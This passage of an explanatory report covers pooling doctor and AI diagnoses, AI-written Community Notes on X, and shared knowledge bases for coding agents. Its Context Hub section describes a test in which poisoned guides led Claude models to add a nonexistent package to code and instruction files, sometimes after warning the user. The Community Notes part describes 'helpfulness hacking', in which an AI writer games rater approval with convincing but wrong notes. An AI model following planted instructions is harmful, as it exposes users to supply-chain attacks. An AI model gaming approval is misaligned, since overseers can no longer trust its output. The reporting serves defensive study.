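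Partial overlap also greatly reduces the weight of the doctors' combined answer. Suppose the doctors all give the same answer in half of the cases and answer independently in the other half, and that each is right 70 per cent of the time in both halves. Three doctors who agree then have a combined weight of only 1.16. No number of unanimous doctors could outvote the model, because if a hundred doctors agree, the case is almost certainly one where their answers are not independent, and their agreement counts about as much as one doctor's answer.

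A real diagnostic service run like the study would also be vulnerable to Sybil attacks, because doctors on Human Dx report their own level of experience and their diagnoses are all given the same weight.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random picks. Among 349 models on a second set, it was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random picks. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, which would mark several models wrong for the same correct answer.

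Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A hospital that replaces five mediocre models with five excellent ones may therefore benefit less from combining them. Models bought from different companies may still make the same errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

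*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Fifteen models answered legal questions, and for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Giving weak and strong models equal votes may also explain part of the vote's lower accuracy, and the formula above would correct for that.

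This is why a less accurate member can be the better addition to a group. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) states that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who makes the same errors. People are useful in such groups because they differ so much from one another. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes experiments by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of 2 to 16 members, in which mixed groups beat both all-human and all-model groups. Some systems directly use differences between people by giving more credit to an answer when members of opposed groups agree on it, as X does with notes that correct posts.

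### Advising a doctor who then decides

Hospitals more often use AI as an adviser. The doctor sees the model's suggestion and makes the final decision. This keeps a person responsible, but the doctor's answer is no longer independent of the model's, and the accuracy of the diagnosis depends on whether the doctor can tell good advice from bad.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

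The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment on identifying birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In the same researchers' experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide very little evidence about pooling independent answers.

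*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI advice with a simple form of pooling. One person and an AI system answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers applied this rule to recorded answers from ten datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy and deepfake videos. It beat advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The second person decided 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

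The two methods differed in how they settled disagreements. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent second person chose it 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, the person rejected the AI's advice 80 per cent of the time, but the second person got the right answer only 47 per cent of the time. The drop from 71 to 47 per cent is a sign of shared errors, because the cases that misled the AI were also hard for people. Pooling still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

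The comparison of arrangements below uses the doctors and the model from the earlier example, with rates of 34 per cent for taking advice and 80 per cent for resisting it. It assumes that errors are independent and that there are two possible answers.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One doctor alone | 70% |
| One doctor who sees the model's answer and then decides | 78% |
| Model and doctor answer separately, and a second doctor settles disagreements | 87% |
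| Model alone | 90% |
| Weighted vote of the model and three doctors | 91% |

Adding a second doctor makes the group less accurate than the model alone because this rule lets two doctors outvote the model, even though their combined weight is too small to justify that. A hospital might still prefer this rule because at least one doctor has independently reached each final diagnosis and can take responsibility for it.

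Over-reliance, or following wrong advice, was the less common mistake in these datasets, but it could become more common as models improve, because people have less reason to check an adviser that is nearly always right. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. A persuasive model could make over-reliance worse by arguing well for a wrong answer. Berger and colleagues warn that doctors who rely on advice may lose skill, which would make their independent votes less useful.

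Feedback may help people use advice better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants learned the correct answer after each case in only ten. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. None of the experiments compared people who got feedback with people who didn't, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. Doctors in hospitals may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out.

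### Whether doctors still help newer models

Trials with doctors show the same gap between a model's own accuracy and that of the doctors it advises. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways for doctors to work with a model. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, received difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5.

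| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score for reasoning) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (accuracy) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (correct diagnosis among the top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In the kidney trial, doctors rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. They corrected only 85 of the 178 responses in which they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Of the 69 responses that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion.

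These trials show that a doctor with the final say can make a strong model's answers worse. But none of them pooled the doctors' independent answers with the model's, so doctors might still have something to add. Whether pooling helps with current models is unknown, and even GPT-5 is now more than a year old. The benefit has probably shrunk, since doctors improved the best of the 2023–24 models least and can add very little to a model that is nearly always right.

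Doctors may add more to a model's diagnosis in a clinic than on a written vignette, where both read the same text. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath or is hiding how much they drink, which a model that reads only the notes will miss. Knowing something the model doesn't makes the doctor more likely to be right when the model is wrong.

A hospital could also ask doctors only about the cases where the model is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this outside medicine, on a rating task where people were less accurate than the AI overall. On the examples where the AI had low confidence, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people. Sending those examples to people and leaving the rest to the AI gave better results than using the AI for everything. The method relies on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its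 accuracy, since doctors would not see the cases where the model was confident but wrong.

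## Human and AI writers correcting posts on X

The social network X has a programme called Community Notes, which adds short corrections, with links to sources, beneath misleading posts. People and AI systems both write these notes, but only people rate them, and X uses the ratings to decide which notes to show. In the diagnosis study, by contrast, doctors and language models both voted on the answer.

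### How X scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a small pilot called Birdwatch, and X started putting notes beneath posts in November 2022. Volunteers propose notes, and other volunteers rate each one "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X then shows the note, rejects it or leaves it undecided until more ratings arrive. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X shows it and at least five before X rejects it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme.

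Under a simple majority vote, whichever political side had more raters could publish what it liked. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core:

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $r_{un}$ is the rating that the model predicts rater $u$ will give note $n$. "Helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

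- $\mu$, the overall mean, is how favourably people rate notes in general.
- $i_u$, the rater intercept, is how generous this rater is. A "helpful" from someone who likes nearly every note tells the algorithm little.
- $i_n$, the note intercept, is how well the note does once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score, and X shows notes that score above a threshold.
- $f_u \cdot f_n$, the rater factor times the note factor, is how well the note's slant suits the rater's viewpoint. It raises the prediction if the two have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

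The algorithm has no data on how raters vote in elections. It calculates the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting rater factor closely follows political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous, so their intercepts are 0. Eighty raters on the left have a factor of −1 and twenty on the right have a factor of +1. Everyone on the left finds note A helpful and nobody on the right does. Both sides find note B moderately helpful.

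| | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Average of all 100 ratings | Note factor | Note intercept (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

For note A, the formula predicts ratings of 0.5 + (−1)(−0.5) = 1 from raters on the left and 0.5 + (1)(−0.5) = 0 from raters on the right. Slant explains these ratings completely, so nothing is left for the intercept. Slant explains nothing about note B's ratings, so the full 0.2 by which their average exceeds the mean goes into its score. The bridging algorithm therefore ranks note B above note A, although note A would rank higher by average rating.

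The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, with a penalty that stays the same however many ratings a note has. Take a note with no slant whose $m$ ratings are on average $d$ above the mean. If the penalty has strength $\lambda$, the score is

$$i_n = \frac{m\,d}{m+\lambda}$$

With an illustrative $\lambda$ of 10, note B would score 0.10 after ten ratings and 0.18 after ninety. This keeps a few lucky early ratings from getting a note published, but it also disadvantages notes that arrive late and get fewer ratings.

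### What AI writers are allowed to do

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can register one, but it must pass a test on 50 of its notes before raters see any. At least 95 per cent of those notes must have working links, and at least 98 per cent must pass an abuse filter. A model trained on past ratings also checks whether the notes address the post's claim without adding opinions.

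People can write a note on any post. AI writers choose from lists that X compiles from users' requests for a note and from replies such as "@grok is this true?". X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, based on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that X shows, minus the number that X rejects, divided by its total. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. Raters see a label on AI-written notes.

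### Two evaluations that seem to disagree

Li and Bakker built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, the language model Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The writer skipped 29 per cent of posts as probably not misleading and another 7 per cent for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets 108,169 ratings in total.

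R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers every note from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 from 24 AI accounts.

| | Li and Bakker: AI | Li and Bakker: human | R Street Institute: AI | R Street Institute: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that X showed | 13.1% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes that X rejected | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

The human success rate is twice as high in the first study mainly because of which posts it covers. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that their own AI writer had also corrected. Users had requested notes on these posts, so many people were likely to see and rate them. R Street counted all human notes, including those on obscure posts and many warnings about cryptocurrency scams. AI writers can only choose from posts on which users have requested notes, which gives them an advantage in R Street's comparison.

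Li and Bakker's raw figures are biased the other way. Their AI writer couldn't start until enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both AI and human notes, two thirds of the human notes came first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, so the penalty lowered the AI notes' scores more.

They corrected for this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings instead of final outcomes, using a statistical model that accounted for each rater's politics and how generously they rated notes in general. Raters at the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the advantage shrank towards both extremes. On the average AI note, 80 per cent of left-leaning raters and 73 per cent of right-leaning raters chose "helpful", compared with 68 and 67 per cent on the average human note.

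The researchers then kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, and ran X's algorithm again on those 13,721 ratings. AI notes had an average score of 0.21 and human notes 0.18. With so few ratings left, the algorithm would have shown only about 2 per cent of either kind, and the difference between them could easily be chance.

Other checks in the same paper suggest that AI and human notes perform about equally. Among AI and human notes written within an hour of each other, X showed 21.6 per cent of the AI notes and 22.8 per cent of the human ones. When Li and Bakker paired AI and human notes on the same post and gave every post equal weight, the AI note had the higher score 46 per cent of the time. Raters seem to like the AI notes a little more, but there is no good evidence that X shows them more often when both kinds get the same exposure.

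R Street tried to deal with undecided notes by leaving them out. Among the notes that X had either shown or rejected, it had shown 88.8 per cent of those by AI writers and 68.5 per cent of those by humans. R Street then applied each AI writer's success rate to that writer's notes with too few ratings, 7,040 in total, and estimated that X would show about 6,200 of them if enough people rated them. This estimate is probably far too high, because raters choose what to rate and may have skipped many of those notes because they weren't very useful.

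AI writers also differ a lot from one another, so a result for one good writer doesn't carry over to the next system someone registers. The seven busiest in R Street's data all had success rates above 86 per cent on this measure, but two smaller ones had 46 and 32 per cent, well below the average human writer. Li and Bakker tested only their own writer because they could document how it worked, and left the description of all the AI writers to a separate paper by Gong and Wu.

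### X's own AI writes half of the published notes

AI accounts proposed 93 Community Notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Their share of all proposed notes reached 12.7 per cent in March, and their share of the notes that users see grew even faster. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes that users saw in the first three weeks of May, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Mantzarlis's running count of the AI share, which also includes notes that AI systems and people write together, peaked at 58.8 per cent on 5 May.

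R Street said it could not determine who ran these accounts, but it described the most productive ones as the work of small operators, often individuals. Mantzarlis described the operators as hobbyists and researchers. In September, Miller and colleagues reported that X's own team runs the largest AI writer through several accounts. In June this Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X showed. Outsiders have had less impact. Of 65 accounts that started the entry test, 32 published a note for rating and 19 were still active in June, including X's own.

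Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to human work. X showed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, and in June, no human had proposed a note for 42 per cent of the posts with a published note. But the figures also suggest that people are publishing fewer notes. For every 100 notes that X showed a day before AI writers arrived, it now shows 186. If X's own AI writer still produces 52 per cent of them, about 89 come from everyone else, including other AI writers. This is a rough estimate because the 86 and 52 per cent figures come from different months.

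The timing has also changed. X now offers established AI writers much longer lists of posts, and posts reach those lists sooner. When the Community Writer and someone else both propose a note that stays up, the Community Writer is first 60 per cent of the time. Early notes collect more ratings, so raw comparisons from 2026 may make X's writer look better than it is, for the same reason that raw comparisons made Li and Bakker's look worse.

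### Trust in the raters

When X announced its plan in July 2025, the former UK technology minister Damian Collins accused it of "leaving it to bots to edit the news". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fears AI factcheckers on X could increase promotion of conspiracy theories* (2025) reports that Keith Coleman, who runs the programme, replied that people would still review every note before X showed it.

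Li and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, develop this into a general argument that people trust the notes because of who evaluates them, not who drafts them. Nathan Young, in *World's First AI Community Note*, similarly distinguishes writing a fact-check from deciding to display it. Readers don't need to know whether a note's author was honest, careful or human, because people with opposing views have approved the text. AI systems can then write many notes quickly, while people concentrate on breaking news, specialist subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how others will take them.

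On this view, it shouldn't matter that X's own AI writes so many of the notes. X says its writer uses the same interface and faces the same test and limits as any other. It also publishes the rating algorithm and the ratings, so outsiders can recompute the scores. But X decides which posts go on the lists, how many notes a writer may submit and how high the threshold is. It has trained a version of its Grok model specifically on Community Notes data, though its rules forbid users of its interfaces from training or fine-tuning leading models on X's content.

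### Too few ratings to go round

Raters can only vouch for notes they read. If writers propose 1,000 notes a day and volunteers supply 20,000 ratings, each note gets 20 on average. If AI writers then triple the number of notes and volunteers supply no more ratings, the average falls below 7, and a typical note no longer gets the ten ratings it needs. In June, 54 per cent of undecided notes already had fewer than ten ratings.

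X tries to reduce the number of ratings that its AI writer, the Community Writer, uses. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note, and the writer skips most of the rest. Other models filter out weak drafts. Once a note has three ratings, another model checks it every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail. The Community Writer produced 52 per cent of published notes with only 22 per cent of all ratings, so each published note from other writers took nearly four times as many ratings. R Street found a similar gap across all AI writers, with 304 ratings per published AI note and 908 per published human note.

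Some of this saving comes from choosing posts where a note is likely to succeed, which leaves the harder ones to people. Deleting notes early also gives a few raters a lot of power. X's system does give the deletion model data on which viewpoints the ratings came from, so the model can adjust when the early ratings come mostly from one side.

AI writers waste raters' time by correcting posts that don't need correction. R Street counted 277,282 ratings in which volunteers called an AI note unnecessary, and estimates that these took 6,900 hours. One such note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. In Li and Bakker's study, raters called the note unnecessary in 37 per cent of unfavourable ratings on AI notes, compared with 26 per cent on human notes.

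R Street proposes adding AI raters that are trained on ratings from people with different politics and given less weight than human raters. This would relieve the shortage, but it would also weaken the founders' argument, which relies on people making the decision. Li and colleagues would rather help people rate faster. For example, one AI system could argue against a note and another for it while a person judges. X could also reuse an approved note when the same claim appears again, although a wrong match would put a correction on a post where nobody had approved one.

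Asking people for more than a rating makes the shortage of participants worse. X also has collaborative notes, which an AI system drafts and then revises in response to people's suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that suggestions made these notes more helpful, especially suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. X still showed collaborative notes less often than notes by people or AI systems working alone, largely because too few people took part.

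### Writing for the raters' approval

X trains its AI writer on what raters have liked before. With each of two language models, the writer drafts up to three notes and keeps the one that scores best on a model of raters' preferences. Another model predicts whether raters will approve the draft, and another compares it with the latest 100 successful notes and the latest 100 failed ones. Outside developers use similar methods. In *How this bot compares to other AI Community Notes writers*, Alex Mahadevan ranks language models mainly by a judge's estimate of whether X's raters would find their notes helpful.

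Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a writer learns to produce notes that are persuasive and neutral in tone but wrong. The hit rate would not reveal this. For example, if 90 of a writer's 100 drafts are accurate, and raters approve half of the accurate drafts and a tenth of the inaccurate ones, X shows 45 accurate notes and 1 inaccurate one. If the developer then tunes the writer until its inaccurate drafts are as convincing as its accurate ones, X shows 45 accurate notes and 5 inaccurate ones. The hit rate rises from 46 to 50 per cent, so X would let the writer submit more notes, even though the share of its published notes that are wrong has risen from 2 to 10 per cent.

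Raters seem to reward mostly the right things. In Li and Bakker's study, they were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or speculative than human notes, and more likely to praise the AI notes' sources. An independent rating service also scored the outlets cited in AI notes higher for factual reporting, at an average of 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.2 for human notes. However, the service covered only 58 per cent of the links in AI notes and 38 per cent of those in human notes, and a reliable outlet doesn't help if the article doesn't support the note. X's writer checks for some mismatches by comparing screenshots of the post and the source. For example, if a note claims that a photograph is old, the source has to contain the same photograph.

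Human note writers want approval too, but each learns from a few dozen attempts and has their own habits. A single AI writer can learn from the whole archive and apply one trick to thousands of notes. Li and colleagues also expect AI notes to drift towards one bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding writers for trying new approaches as well as for predicted approval.

### Helpful notes and true notes

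Ratings of notes are opinions, unlike the step-by-step check of a formal proof. Li and Bakker, R Street, and Miller and colleagues did not have experts check whether the published AI notes were true. The closest evidence in their papers is that raters who disliked a note marked it as incorrect 24 per cent of the time for AI notes and 23 per cent for human notes. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97 per cent were entirely accurate, but those notes date from before AI writers, and vaccines have plenty of authoritative sources. Li and Bakker's AI writer also did especially well on health, but it had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated images and video, which are difficult to check with a search.

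A false note can do harm even if raters never approve it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Only some users could see the draft, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

More often, the system fails by showing no note. In the example above, note A could be true and still score zero because one side dislikes it. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building an AI writer to answer rumours about the American midterms and finding that being accurate and neutral did not guarantee a correction's approval. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1 per cent of the posts it examined that made false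 claims about those elections. AI writers may narrow this gap somewhat. In R Street's data, X showed 15.8 per cent of AI writers' notes on politics, compared with 5.7 per cent of human writers' notes, though these figures are also affected by differences in which posts the two groups cover.

Defenders of the programme can reply that requiring agreement is meant to hold back disputed notes, and that a correction from an official body often fails to persuade the people who most need it. Miller and colleagues cite one study which found that reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) saw community notes as a complement to their own work, suited to simpler claims, and wanted people to review what AI writers produce. AI notes often cite news agencies and fact-checking sites. If those organisations shrink because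 platforms stop paying for their work, AI writers will have less to cite, and raters will have less to check the notes against.

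## Shared knowledge bases for coding agents

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions and vote on one another's answers. It opened in 2008, and by 2014 it was receiving more than 200,000 questions a month. In December 2025 it received 3,862, about as many as in its first month. Mozilla.ai, a company set up by the makers of the Firefox browser, gave these figures in *cq*, a post announcing a knowledge base for AI coding agents. According to the post, the fall began around the time ChatGPT launched.

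The timing suggests that many programmers now ask a chatbot instead. They get an answer faster, but nobody else sees it. On Stack Overflow, one answer could help thousands of people who later had the same problem, and AI companies trained their models on the archive. Those models know less about software that has changed since their training. An agent may write a configuration file that calls for versions several releases out of date. If it works out the correction, that knowledge is usually lost when the session ends, and the next agent makes the same mistake.

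### One note's path through cq

Mozilla.ai's system, also named cq, stores short notes, called knowledge units, that agents write for other agents. An agent searches the notes before it starts unfamiliar work and proposes a new one when it learns something they don't cover.

*Quickstart*, a page of cq's documentation, gives the example of an interface to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Websites normally answer a successful request with the status code 200, but this interface returns 200 even when a request has failed, and puts the error later in the reply. An agent that doesn't know this will write a program that treats failures as successes.

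Suppose an agent discovers the problem after several failed attempts. It proposes a unit with a one-line summary, a fuller explanation, a recommended action (check the reply for errors) and tags such as "github" that help other agents find it. cq saves the unit on the developer's own computer and gives it a confidence score of 0.5.

The developer can also ask the agent to look back over a session for lessons it missed. *First Line of Defense for cq* describes a check that then sorts the candidate notes into those that are clean, those with mild concerns and those with serious problems, and suggests rewrites for the last group. Mozilla.ai added the check mainly to catch private information, such as the address of an internal server, before the developer approves a note.

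If the developer's team shares a server, the unit goes there next and waits for a human reviewer. Other agents can't find it until the reviewer approves it. After that, agents can confirm the advice if they find it correct, or flag it if they find it wrong or out of date. Each confirmation adds 0.1 to the confidence score and each flag subtracts 0.15, according to a review of the code, also titled *cq*, by the makers of Commonplace, another knowledge system. Four confirmations would raise the GitHub note from 0.5 to 0.9, and two flags would then lower it to 0.6.

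cq ranks search results by relevance multiplied by confidence, so a note's confidence score affects how early agents see it. A note with a relevance of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.54, which places it above a new note that matches the search perfectly but scores 0.50.

*Architecture*, cq's design document, also describes how notes are retired. If no agent confirms a note for 90 days, its confidence starts to fall. If GitHub changes its interface, a new note can replace the old one. A note that nobody searches for or confirms eventually drops out of the results, but cq keeps a record that it existed.

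### What runs today and what Mozilla.ai plans

When Commonplace's makers reviewed the code in spring 2026, it lacked many features described in the design document. They found a working store with human approval, but no system for verifying identities or automatically filtering malicious notes.

| Part of cq | State |
|---|---|
| Private store on a developer's computer | Running |
| Team store with human approval | Running |
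| Confidence score | Running, as simple addition and subtraction |
| Public commons that any agent can read | Running, with notes from Mozilla.ai only |
| Public notes from outsiders | Planned |
| Verified identities, automatic filters, extra weight for varied confirmations | Designed, but missing from the reviewed code |

Mozilla.ai launched the public commons in spring 2026 as part of a hosted service. Its announcement, *cq exchange*, said that outsiders could not yet nominate notes, and that a commons written only by the company's staff could not stay relevant. In August the project's repository page, *cq*, still listed outside nominations as a future feature. Outsiders therefore have no official way to add harmful notes to the commons, but the planned defences against such notes have not faced a real attack.

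Mozilla.ai also has to persuade people to contribute. Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, the proposal behind cq, asks why a company would publish lessons that help its competitors. He answers that companies already do this with open-source software, and that they can keep anything sensitive in their private store. Notes are also useful to the teams that write them. A team that records the GitHub problem saves its own agents from repeating the mistake, so most of the work is worth doing even if the note is never shared. Publishing it then requires only removing private details and having it reviewed.

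Some companies will still read the commons and give nothing back. This does little harm as long as enough others contribute, because reading a note doesn't use it up. Wilson also proposes an agreement under which contributors aren't liable if an agent follows their notes and causes damage. A company's lawyers might well forbid contributions without this protection, but it leaves anyone who writes or approves a bad note with little to lose except their reputation.

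### Evidence that sharing helps

Wilson describes an agent that saves about 12,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and four minutes by reading a note about a payment service. In his story, 847 agents at 312 organisations have confirmed the note. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

*AgentRxiv* (2025) applies the idea to research. Groups of AI agents, called laboratories, carry out studies and upload their papers to a shared server modelled on those where scientists post papers before peer review. Other laboratories can search for papers on similar topics and build on them. Each paper is available as soon as a laboratory uploads it, so useful methods and mistaken results both spread immediately. cq's team store instead holds every note until a person approves it.

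Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether agents that communicate get more done than agents that don't. In the test, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual computer and the same instructions, and they could all post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The agents in the comparison group worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code. Both groups in the table used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

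| | Agents sharing a forum | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The group with the forum found three times as many flaws for the same number of tokens, but much of this advantage came from being free to search anywhere. The agents working alone had to search the core code, and about half of the forum group's findings were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient. The forum let agents specialise and build tools, and the two groups found only 12 flaws in common, so a company that wants to find as many as possible should use both methods. To measure the forum's value, Anthropic would need to let both groups search the same code.

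Finding flaws is also unusually easy to divide up, since an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another's work. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours, all the games were bad. Agents running two older models proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code, which often conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Agents running two newer models avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. All the groups had a forum, but only the agents running Sonnet 5 completed many changes while also doing real work on shared files.

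In another Anthropic experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also knew facts that the others didn't. In 400 trials per model, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups using other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents could evidently use the facts, but in groups they failed to mention those that only one of them knew, or gave them too little weight once the others agreed. A shared knowledge base might help by collecting what each agent knows before discussion begins, if the agents recognise which facts are worth recording.

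### The Context Hub test

Context Hub, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced, gives coding agents more than 1,000 documents on using other companies' software. Anyone can submit a document, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. In March 2026 Mickey Shmueli tested how agents respond to a poisoned document. He develops LAP, a competing product that takes no documents from the public, so he had an interest in finding a problem. He discloses this in LAP's *“Stack Overflow for AI Agents” Sounds Great*.

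Shmueli wrote two false guides, one for a service that connects bank accounts and one for a service that takes payments. Each guide recommended an extra software package that did not exist and told the agent to list it as a requirement in the project's instruction file, which coding agents read at the start of each session. He tested three Claude models at four levels of effort, with ten runs per guide for each combination, or 240 runs in all.

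| Result in 80 runs per model | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added the false package to the program | 80 (100%) | 35 (44%) | 0 (0%) |
| Added it to the instruction file | 71 (89%) | 46 (58%) | 15 (19%) |
| Warned the user about it | 0 (0%) | 38 (48%) | 39 (49%) |

In some runs, Sonnet told the user that the package looked suspicious and added it anyway. Opus, the most capable of the three, never put the package in the program, but it sometimes wrote the requirement into the instruction file. It did so only with the payments guide, where it also gave fewer warnings. Shmueli suggests that a made-up package seems more plausible for a popular service, though the two guides also differed in other ways.

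Programmers share the instruction file along with the rest of the project, so a colleague's agent may follow the false requirement without ever having seen the poisoned guide. If somebody publishes a malicious package under the same name, everyone who installs it runs the attacker's code. A poisoned guide can do harm the first time an agent reads it, whereas poisoned training data has to get into a model first.

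The test probably overstates how often agents would accept such a document in ordinary use, because Shmueli gave them standing instructions to always consult Context Hub and follow its setup steps. He also kept the false guides on his own computer, so the experiment did not test whether the maintainers would have accepted them. He found that the maintainers approved new documents within hours while proposed security fixes waited without review. In SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, he says he saw no sign of automatic scanning but couldn't be certain what happened internally.

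Other services have had the same weakness. LAP reports that in February 2026 Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Context7, which also supplies documentation to agents. Context7's custom rules feature passed along an attacker's text unfiltered, and the company that runs the service published a fix that month.

Registries of agent skills carry a greater risk. A skill is a package of instructions for doing a type of work, and cq comes with one that covers when to search, propose and confirm. A skill can change how an agent behaves throughout a task, while a note offers advice on a particular problem. Wilson reports that skills.sh, a directory that opened in January 2026, had more than 200 skills by March, and that developers had installed the most popular one over 26,000 times. The directory ranks skills by use, but most people who installed a high-ranking skill probably never read it, so an audit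 has to examine the instructions and any accompanying code.

### When many confirmations count as one

cq's makers hope that notes will earn trust through use. An agent can tell that its program ran after it followed a note, but the program may have a fault that appears only later. Mozilla.ai gives the example of an agent that speeds up a program by removing a step that seems redundant. The step was actually checking incoming data for attacks. Any number of agents could follow the same advice, see a faster program and confirm it.

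As with diagnoses, agreement is weaker evidence when the agents aren't independent. Suppose an agent confirms 90 per cent of the correct notes it tries and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A reader who starts by thinking a note is equally likely to be right or wrong should be 82 per cent sure it's right after one confirmation, and 99 per cent sure after three independent ones. If the three confirmations come from copies that always reach the same verdict, the reader should still be only 82 per cent sure.

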